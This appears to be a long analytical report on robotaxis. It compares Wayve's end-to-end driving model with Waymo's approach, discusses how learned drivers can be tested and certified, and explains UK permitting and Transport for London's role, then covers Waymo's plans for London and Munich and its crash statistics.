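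Waymo's current software has networks that can be trained together, using errors in the final path to correct the earliest stage of perception, which is the central idea of end-to-end learning. Like Wayve, Waymo also distils large models into smaller ones for the car. Wayve often contrasts its approach with an older generation of software that it calls AV1.0, which Kaity Fischer of Wayve described to City AM as a brittle collection of "if this, then that" rules (City AM's *Wayve*). That description fitted many systems when Wayve started in 2017, but it does not fit Waymo's software now.

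Waymo's 2025 report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* provides evidence that more data and computing improve driving. It covers models that predict traffic and plan the car's path, trained on about 500,000 hours of driving. Their performance improved as a power law of the computing used, so each doubling of computing brought a similar proportional gain. Performance also improved in closed-loop tests, in which the model's choices change what happens next. These results support Wayve's case for learning at scale, but they help Waymo just as much.

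Wayve has moved some way towards its rivals. Shirouzu reports that, as well as steering commands, its driving engine produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic and identifies safe paths. GAIA-2 uses an object detector to locate vehicles and people in its training videos.

| | Wayve | Waymo | Mobileye in the ID. Buzz AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Depends on the vehicle | Cameras, lidar, radar | 13 cameras, lidar, radar |
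| Local preparation | No high-definition map | High-definition map | A defined operating area |
| Choosing a path | One end-to-end model | Networks trained together, with explicit objects and lanes | "Fast" and "slow" AI systems |
| Checking the path | "Safety map" from the driving engine | Separate validation layer on board | RSS rules |

The companies now disagree mainly about what to add to the learned model. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", so it keeps its maps and coded rules. Wayve thinks these additions slow expansion and can fail in situations their programmers did not foresee.

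### The 500-city claim

In 2025 Wayve used one driving model across Europe, North America and Japan on what it called the AI-500 Roadshow. It says it was the first company to drive "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities. In machine learning, the term means that a model performs a task in a new setting without having been trained on data from it. Wayve uses it more loosely to mean that it did not fine-tune the model for each city, so the general training data could still have included a little from that city.

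Wayve reports that it had no local data for 219 of the cities where it tested, less than 10 kilometres of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. If the groups do not overlap, they add up to 560 cities, and the model had some local data for 341 of them. City AM's statement that Wayve tested in all these cities without first collecting local data is therefore too strong. Still, ten kilometres is only a drive across town, and testing in so many cities with so little local data is impressive, because a company that has to survey every street could hardly have visited that many in a year.

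It is less clear what Wayve measured. For the first 90 cities, it reported more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, or about 110 hours per city on average. Half of the driving was in dense urban areas, and the roads ranged from Alpine hairpins to the backstreets of Yokohama. The text of Wayve's June 2025 account and February 2026 release doesn't state how often supervisors took over or what would have counted as failing a city.

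Journalists' accounts of their rides add only a little information. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) describes a Wayve car that avoided jaywalkers and cyclists and found its way through roadworks. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a ride in Detroit where the car stopped at a junction because a construction worker was gesturing at it. The safety operator gestured back and took over. Stopping was reasonable, but a driverless taxi would also have needed a way to get moving again.

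Other evidence suggests that local data still helps. In 2025, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's model drove nearly as well on American roads as on British ones after training on 500 hours of American data. According to a summary of an interview with Kendall in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, adapting to new vehicles and cities takes weeks. Wayve seems to start driving in a city without tuning its model for it, then adapt the model somewhat before launching a commercial service.

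### Many cities with a human, or one without

A tour of 500 cities tests whether driving software can handle unfamiliar places. A driverless taxi that operates in one city may be very well adapted to it, but it has to handle everything that happens there, including the one delivery in thousands that goes wrong. With a supervisor aboard, the software only has to drive well almost all the time, because the supervisor can handle the rest.

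The statistical "rule of three" shows how far apart these standards are. If something has not happened in n hours, its true rate is below 3 divided by n per hour, with about 95% confidence. If Wayve's cars had driven their first 10,000 hours without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as one in roughly 3,300 hours. A fleet of 100 taxis, each working ten hours a day, would drive 3,300 hours in less than four days.

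Wayve has driven more than 10,000 hours, since the roadshow continued after those 90 cities, and it also uses simulation. But at an average of 20 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is about 200,000 miles, compared with Waymo's 100 million miles without a driver. Wayve would need a very large amount of supervised driving, with every intervention counted, to make a comparable case from road data alone.

Researchers' usual tests are also weakest on rare events. To address this, Waymo published a dataset, described in *WOD-E2E* (2025). It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily driving. Human raters judged possible responses, because a difficult scene often has several acceptable ones. Waiting behind the van and passing it slowly might both be fine, but a test that compares the software with one recorded driver would mark one of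 them as an error.

### What outside research has found

Researchers outside the companies have tested smaller end-to-end models in unfamiliar cities, with less encouraging results than Wayve's tour. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of one such model, SparseDrive, on three districts of Singapore after training only on recordings from Boston.

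In Boston, the model's planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the path the human driver took. In Singapore, the error rose to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. The share of planned paths that would have led to a collision rose at least tenfold, from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. When the researchers let the model adapt as it went along, the collision rate fell in every Singapore district, to between 0.06% and 0.47%, but stayed well above Boston's.

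The test was hard because traffic in Singapore drives on the left and the model had learned from a single American city. Wayve's model has learned from dozens of countries, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform. They do show that an end-to-end design doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise. The model also needs varied data, which Wayve has spent years collecting.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) went in the other direction, adapting driving models from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without any recordings of people driving in the new cities. In both cities, the adapted models did substantially better than the same models without adaptation.

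End-to-end driving models get inflated scores when they are tested on streets included in their training data, according to *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). Wayve guarded against this with GAIA-2 by using certain areas only for evaluation, not training.

The best models score above 90 on the first version of NAVSIM, a popular research test. But *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that this version always starts from the position of a competent human driver, so it doesn't test whether a car that has drifted too close to a van can recover. The second version tests this by shifting the car's position and generating the new camera view. None of these studies tested Wayve's own model, which would require access to Wayve's software or its intervention records.

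### Can anyone inspect and certify a learned driver?

Suppose the car passes the van too closely and hits the cyclist. In an older system, engineers could check whether the perception program had missed the cyclist or the planner had chosen too narrow a gap. In an end-to-end model, the cause lies somewhere among a vast number of interacting parameters. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) identifies this "black box" character as a main theme of research on AI safety assurance, along with the related problems that small changes in the input can change the output unexpectedly and that it is hard to explain why a given input led to a given output.

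The black box complicates certification because manufacturers usually support a safety claim with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For the van scene, the top claim might be that the car always leaves an oncoming cyclist enough room. If the software has separate components, the company can support that claim by showing how reliably the detector finds cyclists and that the planner never accepts a gap below a certain width. With an end-to-end model, it has to rely much more on tests of the whole system's behaviour and argue that they covered enough situations.

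Standards do not yet specify how much testing is enough. The main standard for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, sets safety objectives but does not prescribe how to verify them (*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, 2026). To help fill this gap, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) uses an open model called SimLingo to develop reusable safety arguments for learned models that combine vision, language and action.

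The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles mostly under the existing type-approval rules, and lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules. *Robotaxis* goes too far in saying that the Act makes explainable decisions a legal condition for approving autonomous vehicles.

Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, shares the academics' worry. He called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan plans to use the software for driver assistance but is still assessing it.

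Wayve replies that readable rules give a false sense of safety. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted, whereas people stay safe because they become cautious when they don't know what comes next. The Hamburg van partly supports this, since a rule about a painted line left it stuck in traffic. But the van was safe while it was stuck, and an operator could see exactly why it had stopped. Learned driving software that misjudges an unfamiliar scene may keep driving as if nothing were wrong.

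The safety map is Wayve's more direct answer. If the software shows which areas it classifies as safe, an inspector can compare them with what was there. How much this helps depends on whether the map is independent of the path. Shirouzu describes both as products of the same driving engine, which suggests that one error could affect both. If the model misses the cyclist, the map may mark the cyclist's lane as safe. Waymo's validation layer is separate, but it also uses signals from a learned network, so it could have the same problem. Waymo's lidar and radar do, though, give it other ways to detect a cyclist the cameras miss.

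Researchers are also examining the internal workings of driving models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) links errors in a model's internal predictions about other road users to errors in its plans. If this kind of analysis worked reliably on a commercial system, investigators could tell whether the car had failed to predict the cyclist's movement or had predicted it correctly but planned badly.

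Wayve also points to simulation and shared safety frameworks. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Sarah Gates, its director of public policy, praised the British project DriveSafeAI as a model for evidence-based frameworks. The project covers how to generate test scenarios, design the system, evaluate the model and validate the simulator. Validating the simulator may matter most to Wayve, because it plans to use generated scenes to test how its cars handle situations they seldom meet on the road.

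Outside experts have not settled on which approach is best. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy, but told Reuters "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". His university works with Wayve on DriveSafeSim, so he is unlikely to be biased against the company. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that may succeed, but he expects safe deployment of driverless systems across the United States to take at least a decade.

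## Why do Wayve's cars in London still carry a driver?

The cars that Uber and Wayve run in London carry a driver because Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed them as private hire vehicles (PHVs), the British legal class for minicabs. A minicab must have a licensed human driver. Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a national permit for trips with nobody in the driver's seat. By mid-October, none of the companies planning a London service had formally applied for one.

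The legal reason for keeping a driver does not establish whether Wayve's software could operate the cars without one, and no British regulator has yet ruled on that.

### The service

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. According to Wayve (2026), anyone in London who orders an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get one of these cars at no extra cost. The cars go anywhere in the city except the airports. Riders can't ask for a Wayve car, but they can decline one before it arrives and switch to an ordinary Uber. They unlock the doors and start the trip from the app, and a screen in the car shows its planned path.

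Uber owns and operates the vehicles and Wayve supplies the software, as the companies had planned since February. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that in August TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 at the launch, alongside 45,000 other licensed drivers on the app. Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, so there is about one car for every 130 square kilometres. More than 100,000 people had joined Uber's interest list before the launch, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London* (2026). Most of them will probably wait a long time for a ride.

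A fleet this small also provides limited evidence about safety. If all 15 cars drove ten hours a day for a year, they would cover about 55,000 hours. By the rule of three, even if they made no serious mistakes in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per 18,000 hours, or one every 18 days for a fleet of 100 taxis driving the same hours.

Reporters who rode in the cars had uneventful trips. Two days before the launch, a Wayve car took a New York Times reporter past Westminster Abbey and Big Ben, and the driver's hands stayed in his lap through pedestrian crossings and roadworks, according to the reporter's article, which The Irish Times republished. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode on a wet morning that week, described the driver's hands as still hovering over the steering wheel, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). In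 June, members of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, had taken a 15-minute ride in Islington. Caroline Russell, who chairs its transport committee, found it smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026).

People outside the cars were less impressed. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, described to the New York Times a traffic jam near Tower Bridge where two autonomous vehicles had met face to face on a one-lane road and were stuck until their safety drivers took over. The transport writer Christian Wolmar cycled past another that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way (Wolmar, 2026, *London is the big test for driverless cars*). Neither man names the company, and Waymo and Baidu were also testing in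 London, so these incidents aren't evidence against Wayve in particular. They do show the kinds of situations a car would have to get out of without a safety driver.

Each of these accounts covers only one ride or incident, so they can't show how often the drivers took over.

### The minicab licences

Under the private hire rules, the operator, the driver and the vehicle each need a licence from the same authority, which in London is TfL. TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* calls this a "triple-lock". TfL also had to approve the modifications that turn an ordinary Mustang Mach-E into a Wayve car. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving.

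Wayve's London cars are not legally self-driving. They operate under the government's code of practice for trials, which has allowed companies to test any level of automation on British roads since 2019. A company needs a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a person who is ready, able and willing to take control. Simon Connick of the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles told the Assembly's transport committee in a letter that companies don't need special permission (Connick, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*). The minicab rules apply only because Uber carries passengers.

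If one of Wayve's cars in London hit a cyclist, the person in the driver's seat would be held responsible much as if they had been steering, even though their job is mainly to watch.

### The permit for driverless trips

The automated passenger services (APS) permit comes from Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Part 5 took effect on 15 May 2026, after the government decided in June 2025 to bring it forward so that companies could run small pilots before the rest of the Act applied. A permit can cover a service in self-driving vehicles, or a trial with safety drivers that is meant to lead to one. Uber and Wayve could therefore have applied for a permit and still kept a driver aboard, but they used the older licences instead.

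For a driverless taxi, the permit is only the last of several approvals. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the process for applicants:

1. **Early talks.** The company describes its vehicle, software and plans to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). They may ask to see the software drive before they accept an application.
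2. **Vehicle approval and registration.** The car must meet the normal technical rules. One without a steering wheel or driver's seat would be unlikely to pass, because the government has not yet adapted those rules.
3. **A vehicle special order.** This exempts the car from rules it cannot meet. The department's example is Regulation 107, on leaving a vehicle unattended, which a car with an empty driver's seat would break.
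4. **Listing.** The transport secretary adds the car to an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. The listing may cover only certain streets, or exclude snow.
5. **The APS permit.** DVSA decides whether the company is fit to carry passengers, and asks for local consent.

The third step is likely to be the hardest for Wayve. To get the special order, a company must show that its software is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The VCA audits how the company develops and tests the software, examines its safety case, and then runs its own spot checks on roads, tracks and in simulation. Any virtual testing the company relied on must be suitable for the purpose, so Wayve would have to persuade the agency that scenes generated by GAIA are realistic enough.

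Remote staff may only give advice. If two driverless cars met nose to nose near Tower Bridge, someone in a control room could suggest that one reverse, but the software would have to do the reversing. A vehicle that needs a person to monitor it for danger does not qualify.

For the permit, DVSA assesses the service, considering the company's finances, reputation and competence, and its plans for complaints, disabled passengers and emergencies. It also visits the operating site and inspects the vehicles. DVSA can do all this while the VCA assesses the software. Permits issued during the pilot will last at most 12 to 18 months. Once the whole Act applies, the maximum should rise to five years, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), and holders will have to apply for renewal between six and two months before expiry.

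Pilot operators will also have to notify regulators of collisions within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 30 days, and keep track of the miles their cars drive empty. These duties come with the special order and the permit, so they do not apply to the cars now on Uber's app. The department intends to make information from the pilots public.

### Transport for London's veto

For any service that resembles a taxi or minicab, DVSA needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. TfL has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. If it refuses with written reasons, the application ends, and there is no specific right of appeal, according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

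The VCA judges how well the car drives, so TfL does not have to. TfL can consider more or less anything else, including the area, the number of vehicles, where they park and how far they drive without passengers.

Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the Assembly's committee that TfL could not attach conditions to a permit it does not issue. "We have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street," Calderato said (quoted in Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

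TfL has slightly more power than this suggests. Because TfL can refuse consent, a company has good reason to accept its terms before DVSA makes the formal request. A permit holder that later wants more vehicles, say 500 instead of 20, must ask DVSA to vary the permit, and DVSA must then ask for TfL's consent again.

TfL has no way to make a service smaller or stop it. Only DVSA can suspend or withdraw a permit. It must notify TfL and consider its views, but it does not need TfL's agreement. It is unclear how far TfL could enforce promises that a company made to win its consent.

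### What the full Act adds in 2027

The government plans to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027. A system of authorisation will then replace the official list, and the Act will divide responsibility for driverless trips among three roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, will have to make sure that the vehicle meets the safety standard, including after software updates. A "no-user-in-charge operator" will oversee the journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The APS permit holder will look after the passengers. One company can take on all three roles, but in London Wayve would be the natural candidate for the first and Uber for the other two.

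The Act's safety standard is close to the one in the pilot. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But it is hard to measure because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, and the pilot guidance does not express it as a number of crashes per million miles.

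An older rule on compensation, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable when a listed car causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist would not first have to work out whether the camera, software or maintenance was to blame. The same rule is due to apply to authorised vehicles after 2027. Passengers are not responsible for how the car drives.

| | Minicab licences, as Uber and Wayve use now | APS permit for a driverless pilot | Driverless service under the full Act |
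|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Always | Not required | Not required |
| Who assesses the software | No self-driving approval needed | VCA | National authorisation |
| Who licenses the service | TfL | DVSA, with TfL's consent | DVSA, with TfL's consent |
| After a crash | The driver is responsible | The insurer pays; the operator reports to regulators | The insurer pays; the self-driving entity answers for the software |
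| Traffic offences | Ordinary enforcement | Ordinary enforcement | New civil penalties |
| Duration | One-year trial | Maximum of 12 to 18 months | Up to five years |

### Why nobody had a permit by December

By 4 September, according to Popa, no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. On 15 October, Wright reported that neither Wayve and Uber, nor Waymo, nor Lyft and Baidu had formally applied to DVSA. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to grant consent, but had given no date for it.

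A company that applied for a permit the day after Wright's article would have needed to pass the VCA's tests and DVSA's checks and get TfL's approval in about seven weeks to hold the permit by early December. It is very unlikely that any company did so, and no operator appears to have obtained a permit.

Popa writes that the driver is there for a legal reason, not a technical one. This is correct but incomplete, because Uber and Wayve chose the legal route that requires a driver. A company confident that its software could handle London alone would have good reason to apply for the one that doesn't, if the authorities were ready to process the application.

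The government originally promised robotaxi services by spring 2026, and anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not producing guidelines. Kersley, who spoke to researchers and to people at TfL and the companies, reported a more complicated story involving infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology. Keir Starmer's government was keen on robotaxis, but Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister in 2026, had not taken a public position by September. Wright describes Burnham's team as uneasy about the pace.

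The companies already planned to use a driver. When applications for the permit opened, Highways Magazine carried a statement, evidently from Wayve, anticipating "our supervised passenger service" that year. The London Assembly's committee also said that Uber and Wayve had been clear from the start about using licensed drivers. So the launch is not evidence that the software fell short of a target or that it could drive alone, and only an application would test the latter. Uber has given no date for removing the drivers. Kendall declined to guess when regulators would allow a wider rollout, while analysts suggested 2027 or even 2028.

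### The London Assembly's report

The London Assembly's transport committee published its findings on 12 October under the headline *DfT v TfL* (London Assembly, 2026). It concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome robotaxi services.

In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the companies' claims in evidence to the committee, which also heard of cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

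Hesitation also causes congestion, as it did when Volkswagen's van in Hamburg held up the cars behind it. Wolmar, who has written a book against driverless cars, thinks a cautious car would never get through the crowds that cross the road outside Holborn station. Empty trips between passengers would add traffic too, and the committee wants companies to monitor them. In June, a former TfL director had already warned of more delays (CILT(UK), *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*, 2026).

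Wolmar also dismisses the companies' safety claims as flimsy because they count only avoided collisions. That seems too harsh, since avoiding collisions is most of what road safety means. Wolmar's stronger argument is that people who switch from the Tube or the bus to a robotaxi could be worse off, even if the robotaxi is safer than a minicab. The overall effect depends on which journeys robotaxis replace, and a dozen cars are too few to find that out.

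Simon Lightwood, the minister for roads and buses, said that self-driving vehicles would open up independent travel for disabled and older people (Highways News, *Applications open for operators to join UK self-driving vehicles pilot scheme*). The committee pointed out, however, that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that a driverless service would have nobody to help a passenger in or out. Both could be right, since a blind passenger might gain a good deal from a car that needs no driver, even though a wheelchair user could not board the current ones.

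The committee had also not heard convincing plans for passengers who fall ill or are assaulted during a ride. Like the worry about help with boarding, this concern applies mainly to a service without a driver, so the current trial can't resolve it.

Londoners were also sceptical. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 residents in June, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them (London Assembly, 2026). The survey took place before the Uber service opened, so few respondents can have ridden in an autonomous vehicle.

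### The drivers' case

Private hire drivers told the committee that they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". Their unions had been campaigning for months. In June, delegates at the GMB union's conference called for laws to protect drivers from job losses and lower earnings (Morning Star, *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*, 2026). The App Drivers & Couriers Union then asked Burnham to make pausing the rollout a first priority in office, and objected to companies using Londoners as "guinea pigs" (Morning Star, *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*).

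The GMB figure of 300,000 seems to be the entire workforce, not a forecast of how many drivers would lose their jobs. IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a petition by another drivers' union, gives 300,000 as the number of drivers working in Britain, about 100,000 of them in London. The government's forecast of up to 38,000 new jobs by 2035 does not subtract the driving jobs that would disappear. A minicab driver would also not necessarily get one of the new jobs in engineering or fleet maintenance, which is why the committee asked for planning on retraining and redeployment.

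Fifteen cars that each carry a driver do not threaten anyone's work yet, but the drivers campaigning against robotaxis want protection before the companies build large fleets. A campaign on the petition site Organise, with almost 5,000 signatures, asks for a pause on permits until TfL has published a safety and employment framework, and for a public consultation before any full rollout (Organise, *Stop the robotaxi rollout for good*). IWGB addresses its petition to the mayor, Sadiq Khan, and says that he and TfL's commissioner have the power to say no, which is true for driverless services that resemble minicabs.

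### Who should control the permits?

The committee wants more than a veto and asked the government to let TfL issue and withdraw APS permits, and set limits on fleet size, once the full rules take effect in 2027. Khan was also lobbying for greater powers and had raised the possibility of a cap because of congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

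The government had set out its case in Connick's letter in June, four months before the committee reported. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, had recommended national permits for consistency and expertise. Old licensing categories also fit these vehicles badly. If a hired car can drive itself to the customer's destination, for example, it is hard to say whether the business is a car club or a minicab firm. Connick wrote that there were "no plans to change these roles", but the government would keep them under review as services grew.

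These are good reasons for a single national body to test the software. It would be wasteful for every city to employ its own experts on neural networks, and a car that is safe enough for Leeds should not need another test in Bradford. The same reasons are much weaker grounds for deciding nationally how many robotaxis central London can hold, because that depends on local roads, buses and kerb space, which TfL already manages. The government could leave the safety tests with the VCA and still let TfL cap the number of robotaxis. The committee's proposal goes further and would also let TfL withdraw permits.

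The industry mostly wants predictability. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents companies in the capital, asked for "a clear route to market" in its evidence to the committee. Waymo said in September that it was ready to work with London to earn the city's consent. A cap would be a serious problem for companies that hope to spread their costs over large fleets, but they might still find a published limit easier to plan around than a veto with no published criteria.

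Wright thinks the committee's argument should appeal to Burnham, who as mayor of Greater Manchester favoured moving power out of Whitehall. On 3 December, the Assembly also asked Khan and TfL to research how autonomous vehicles could serve public transport instead (London Assembly, 2026, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*).

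## How close is Waymo to driverless service in London and Munich?

By early December 2026, Waymo had not opened a driverless service in London or Munich. Its cars in London still had trained staff at the wheel, and the company had missed its September target. In Munich, it began work only in the autumn and aims to open towards the end of 2027. Uber and Wayve avoided waiting for a driverless permit by running their cars as minicabs. Waymo has not done this, so the public can't yet book its cars in London.

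### London

In October 2025, Waymo announced that it would offer rides in London in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel" if it got the necessary permissions (Waymo, 2025). It already had engineering teams in London and Oxford working on simulation. It chose Moove, a fleet management company, to run the depots, charging and cleaning the cars (Fortune, 2025). Waymo planned to start with a small fleet and safety drivers in an area of 259 square kilometres (newmobility.news, *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026*, 2025), about a sixth of Greater London.

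In January 2026 Waymo had about two dozen cars in London, which people were driving manually to map the streets (Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'*). Waymo would next test the software with a safety driver, then move to driverless rides.

Waymo's two reported targets for launching in London, the third and fourth quarters of 2026, both date from January, so the later one probably doesn't reflect a delay. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reports that at an event on 28 January, the company described a pilot in April and a public service from as soon as September. Fortune (2026) also reported a third-quarter target from a January briefing. Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London* (2026) gave a fourth-quarter target in its coverage of a 28 January briefing by Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's European policy head.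 September was probably the earliest date Waymo thought possible, and the fourth quarter a more cautious target.

Waymo's software began driving in London on 14 April, with specialists behind the wheel. By then, staff had driven tens of thousands of miles manually, and Waymo had used those miles to train the software in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). A driverless pilot could not have started in April because the government did not accept permit applications until May.

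Waymo cars have been involved in incidents during the tests. On 27 June, one turning right off the Old Kent Road collided with an oncoming motorbike. People online took a photograph of the scene as proof that autonomous cars are dangerous (O'Malley, 2026), but a photograph can't show whether the software or the specialist was driving, or who was at fault. The same uncertainty applies to the Waymo car that, according to Enfield Dispatch, veered into an active crime scene in Harlesden.

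Before Waymo can sell driverless rides in London, it needs its car on the official self-driving list, a permit from the DVSA and TfL's consent. It had none of these by late August, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). In July, TfL's strategy director said she did not think TfL was "in a rush" to publish its guidelines. In August, the London Assembly's transport committee said it would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage.

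Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (August 2026) reported that Waymo had applied for a British licence. This may have referred to early talks with regulators, because Wright found in mid-October that no London operator had formally applied. The latest account, from the forecasting site FutureSearch, is consistent with Wright's. Waymo confirmed in September that it would seek the driverless permit but gave no launch date. TfL reported on 21 October that no vehicle was on the official list and that no one had asked for its consent. By late November, Waymo had not sold a driverless ride in London.

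A launch in 2026 is now close to impossible. Even if the DVSA had asked for TfL's consent on 5 December, TfL could have taken until 16 January to answer. TfL's missing guidelines only partly explain the delay, because no vehicle had been added to the list either, and TfL has no say in that decision.

### Munich

According to *Waymo To Start Testing in Munich* (Herger, 2026), Waymo founded a German company in Munich in May 2026. *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo set up subsidiaries in several other European countries that summer. Waymo announced the Munich service on 25 August.

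The first steps in Munich are the same as in London. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) describes staff driving the cars by hand, making high-definition maps of the streets, and then testing the software with specialists at the wheel. The announcement doesn't give the fleet size or car model. Within a month, someone had photographed a Waymo vehicle in one of the city's tunnels with a person at the wheel (Herger, *First Waymo Spotted in Munich*, 2026).

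In August, Waymo was still discussing the approvals it needs for Munich with city, state and federal officials. Germany already has a law for driverless vehicles, and politicians were welcoming. Florian Herrmann, who heads Bavaria's state chancellery, promised to cut red tape. London's experience suggests some caution about such promises, because British ministers were just as enthusiastic in October 2025.

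Waymo allowed about 16 months between the announcement and the opening in Munich, compared with 11 to 14 in London. In London, its software started driving six months after the announcement. At that pace, it would start in Munich around the end of February 2027, leaving most of a year for testing and approvals.

Euronews' headline *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) is misleading, because the Zagreb service had been carrying paying passengers, with safety drivers, since April. Waymo could still open the EU's first driverless service for the general public, but several companies could launch one before the end of 2027. Waymo also aims to offer rides in Madrid in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

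### The American service

Only the Chinese companies in the European race have driverless experience comparable to Waymo's. Waymo has completed more than 20 million trips. According to TaxiPoint, around June 2026 it was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week with more than 3,000 vehicles and, by some estimates, a quarter of all ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. By late August it had grown from ten American cities to 11. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September and in Las Vegas two weeks later, bringing the total to about 15.

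In April, the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week without a human at the wheel. Spread over 3,000 vehicles, that is roughly 70,000 miles per car per year.

The new cities suggest that Waymo has become much quicker at opening services, even though it relies on maps. It still spent months mapping Las Vegas for a service area of about 24 square miles.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the places where it operates. It has updated its figures several times, sometimes giving percentages and sometimes multiples. The table shows them all as percentages, so "16 times fewer" becomes 94% fewer. A dash means Waymo did not give the figure in that announcement.

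| Announcement | Driverless distance | Serious-injury crashes | Crashes injuring pedestrians | Crashes injuring cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 100 million miles | – | 92% fewer | – |
| April 2026 | 170 million miles | 92% fewer | – | – |
| August 2026 | Over 217 million miles | 94% fewer | 93% fewer | 83% fewer |

Multiples make small changes look large. Waymo's figure for pedestrian crashes went from "twelve times fewer" to "14x fewer", which is a change from a 92% reduction to a 93% reduction.

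Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that American law requires it to file, and its mileage from the company itself. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and traffic estimates, matched to the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same cities. Some minor injuries are never reported to police, so they adjusted the human injury rate upward.

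Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 92% fewer with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. It had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99% because such crashes are rare. The researchers worked for Waymo. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but they have to rely on the company's mileage figures.

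The newer figures cover more driving but still few serious crashes. In April, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At 4 million miles a week and a 92% reduction, this implies that human drivers would have about one such crash every 4.2 million miles. Over 170 million miles, they would have had about 40 and Waymo about three. If Waymo had three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 78% to 98% given random variation, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

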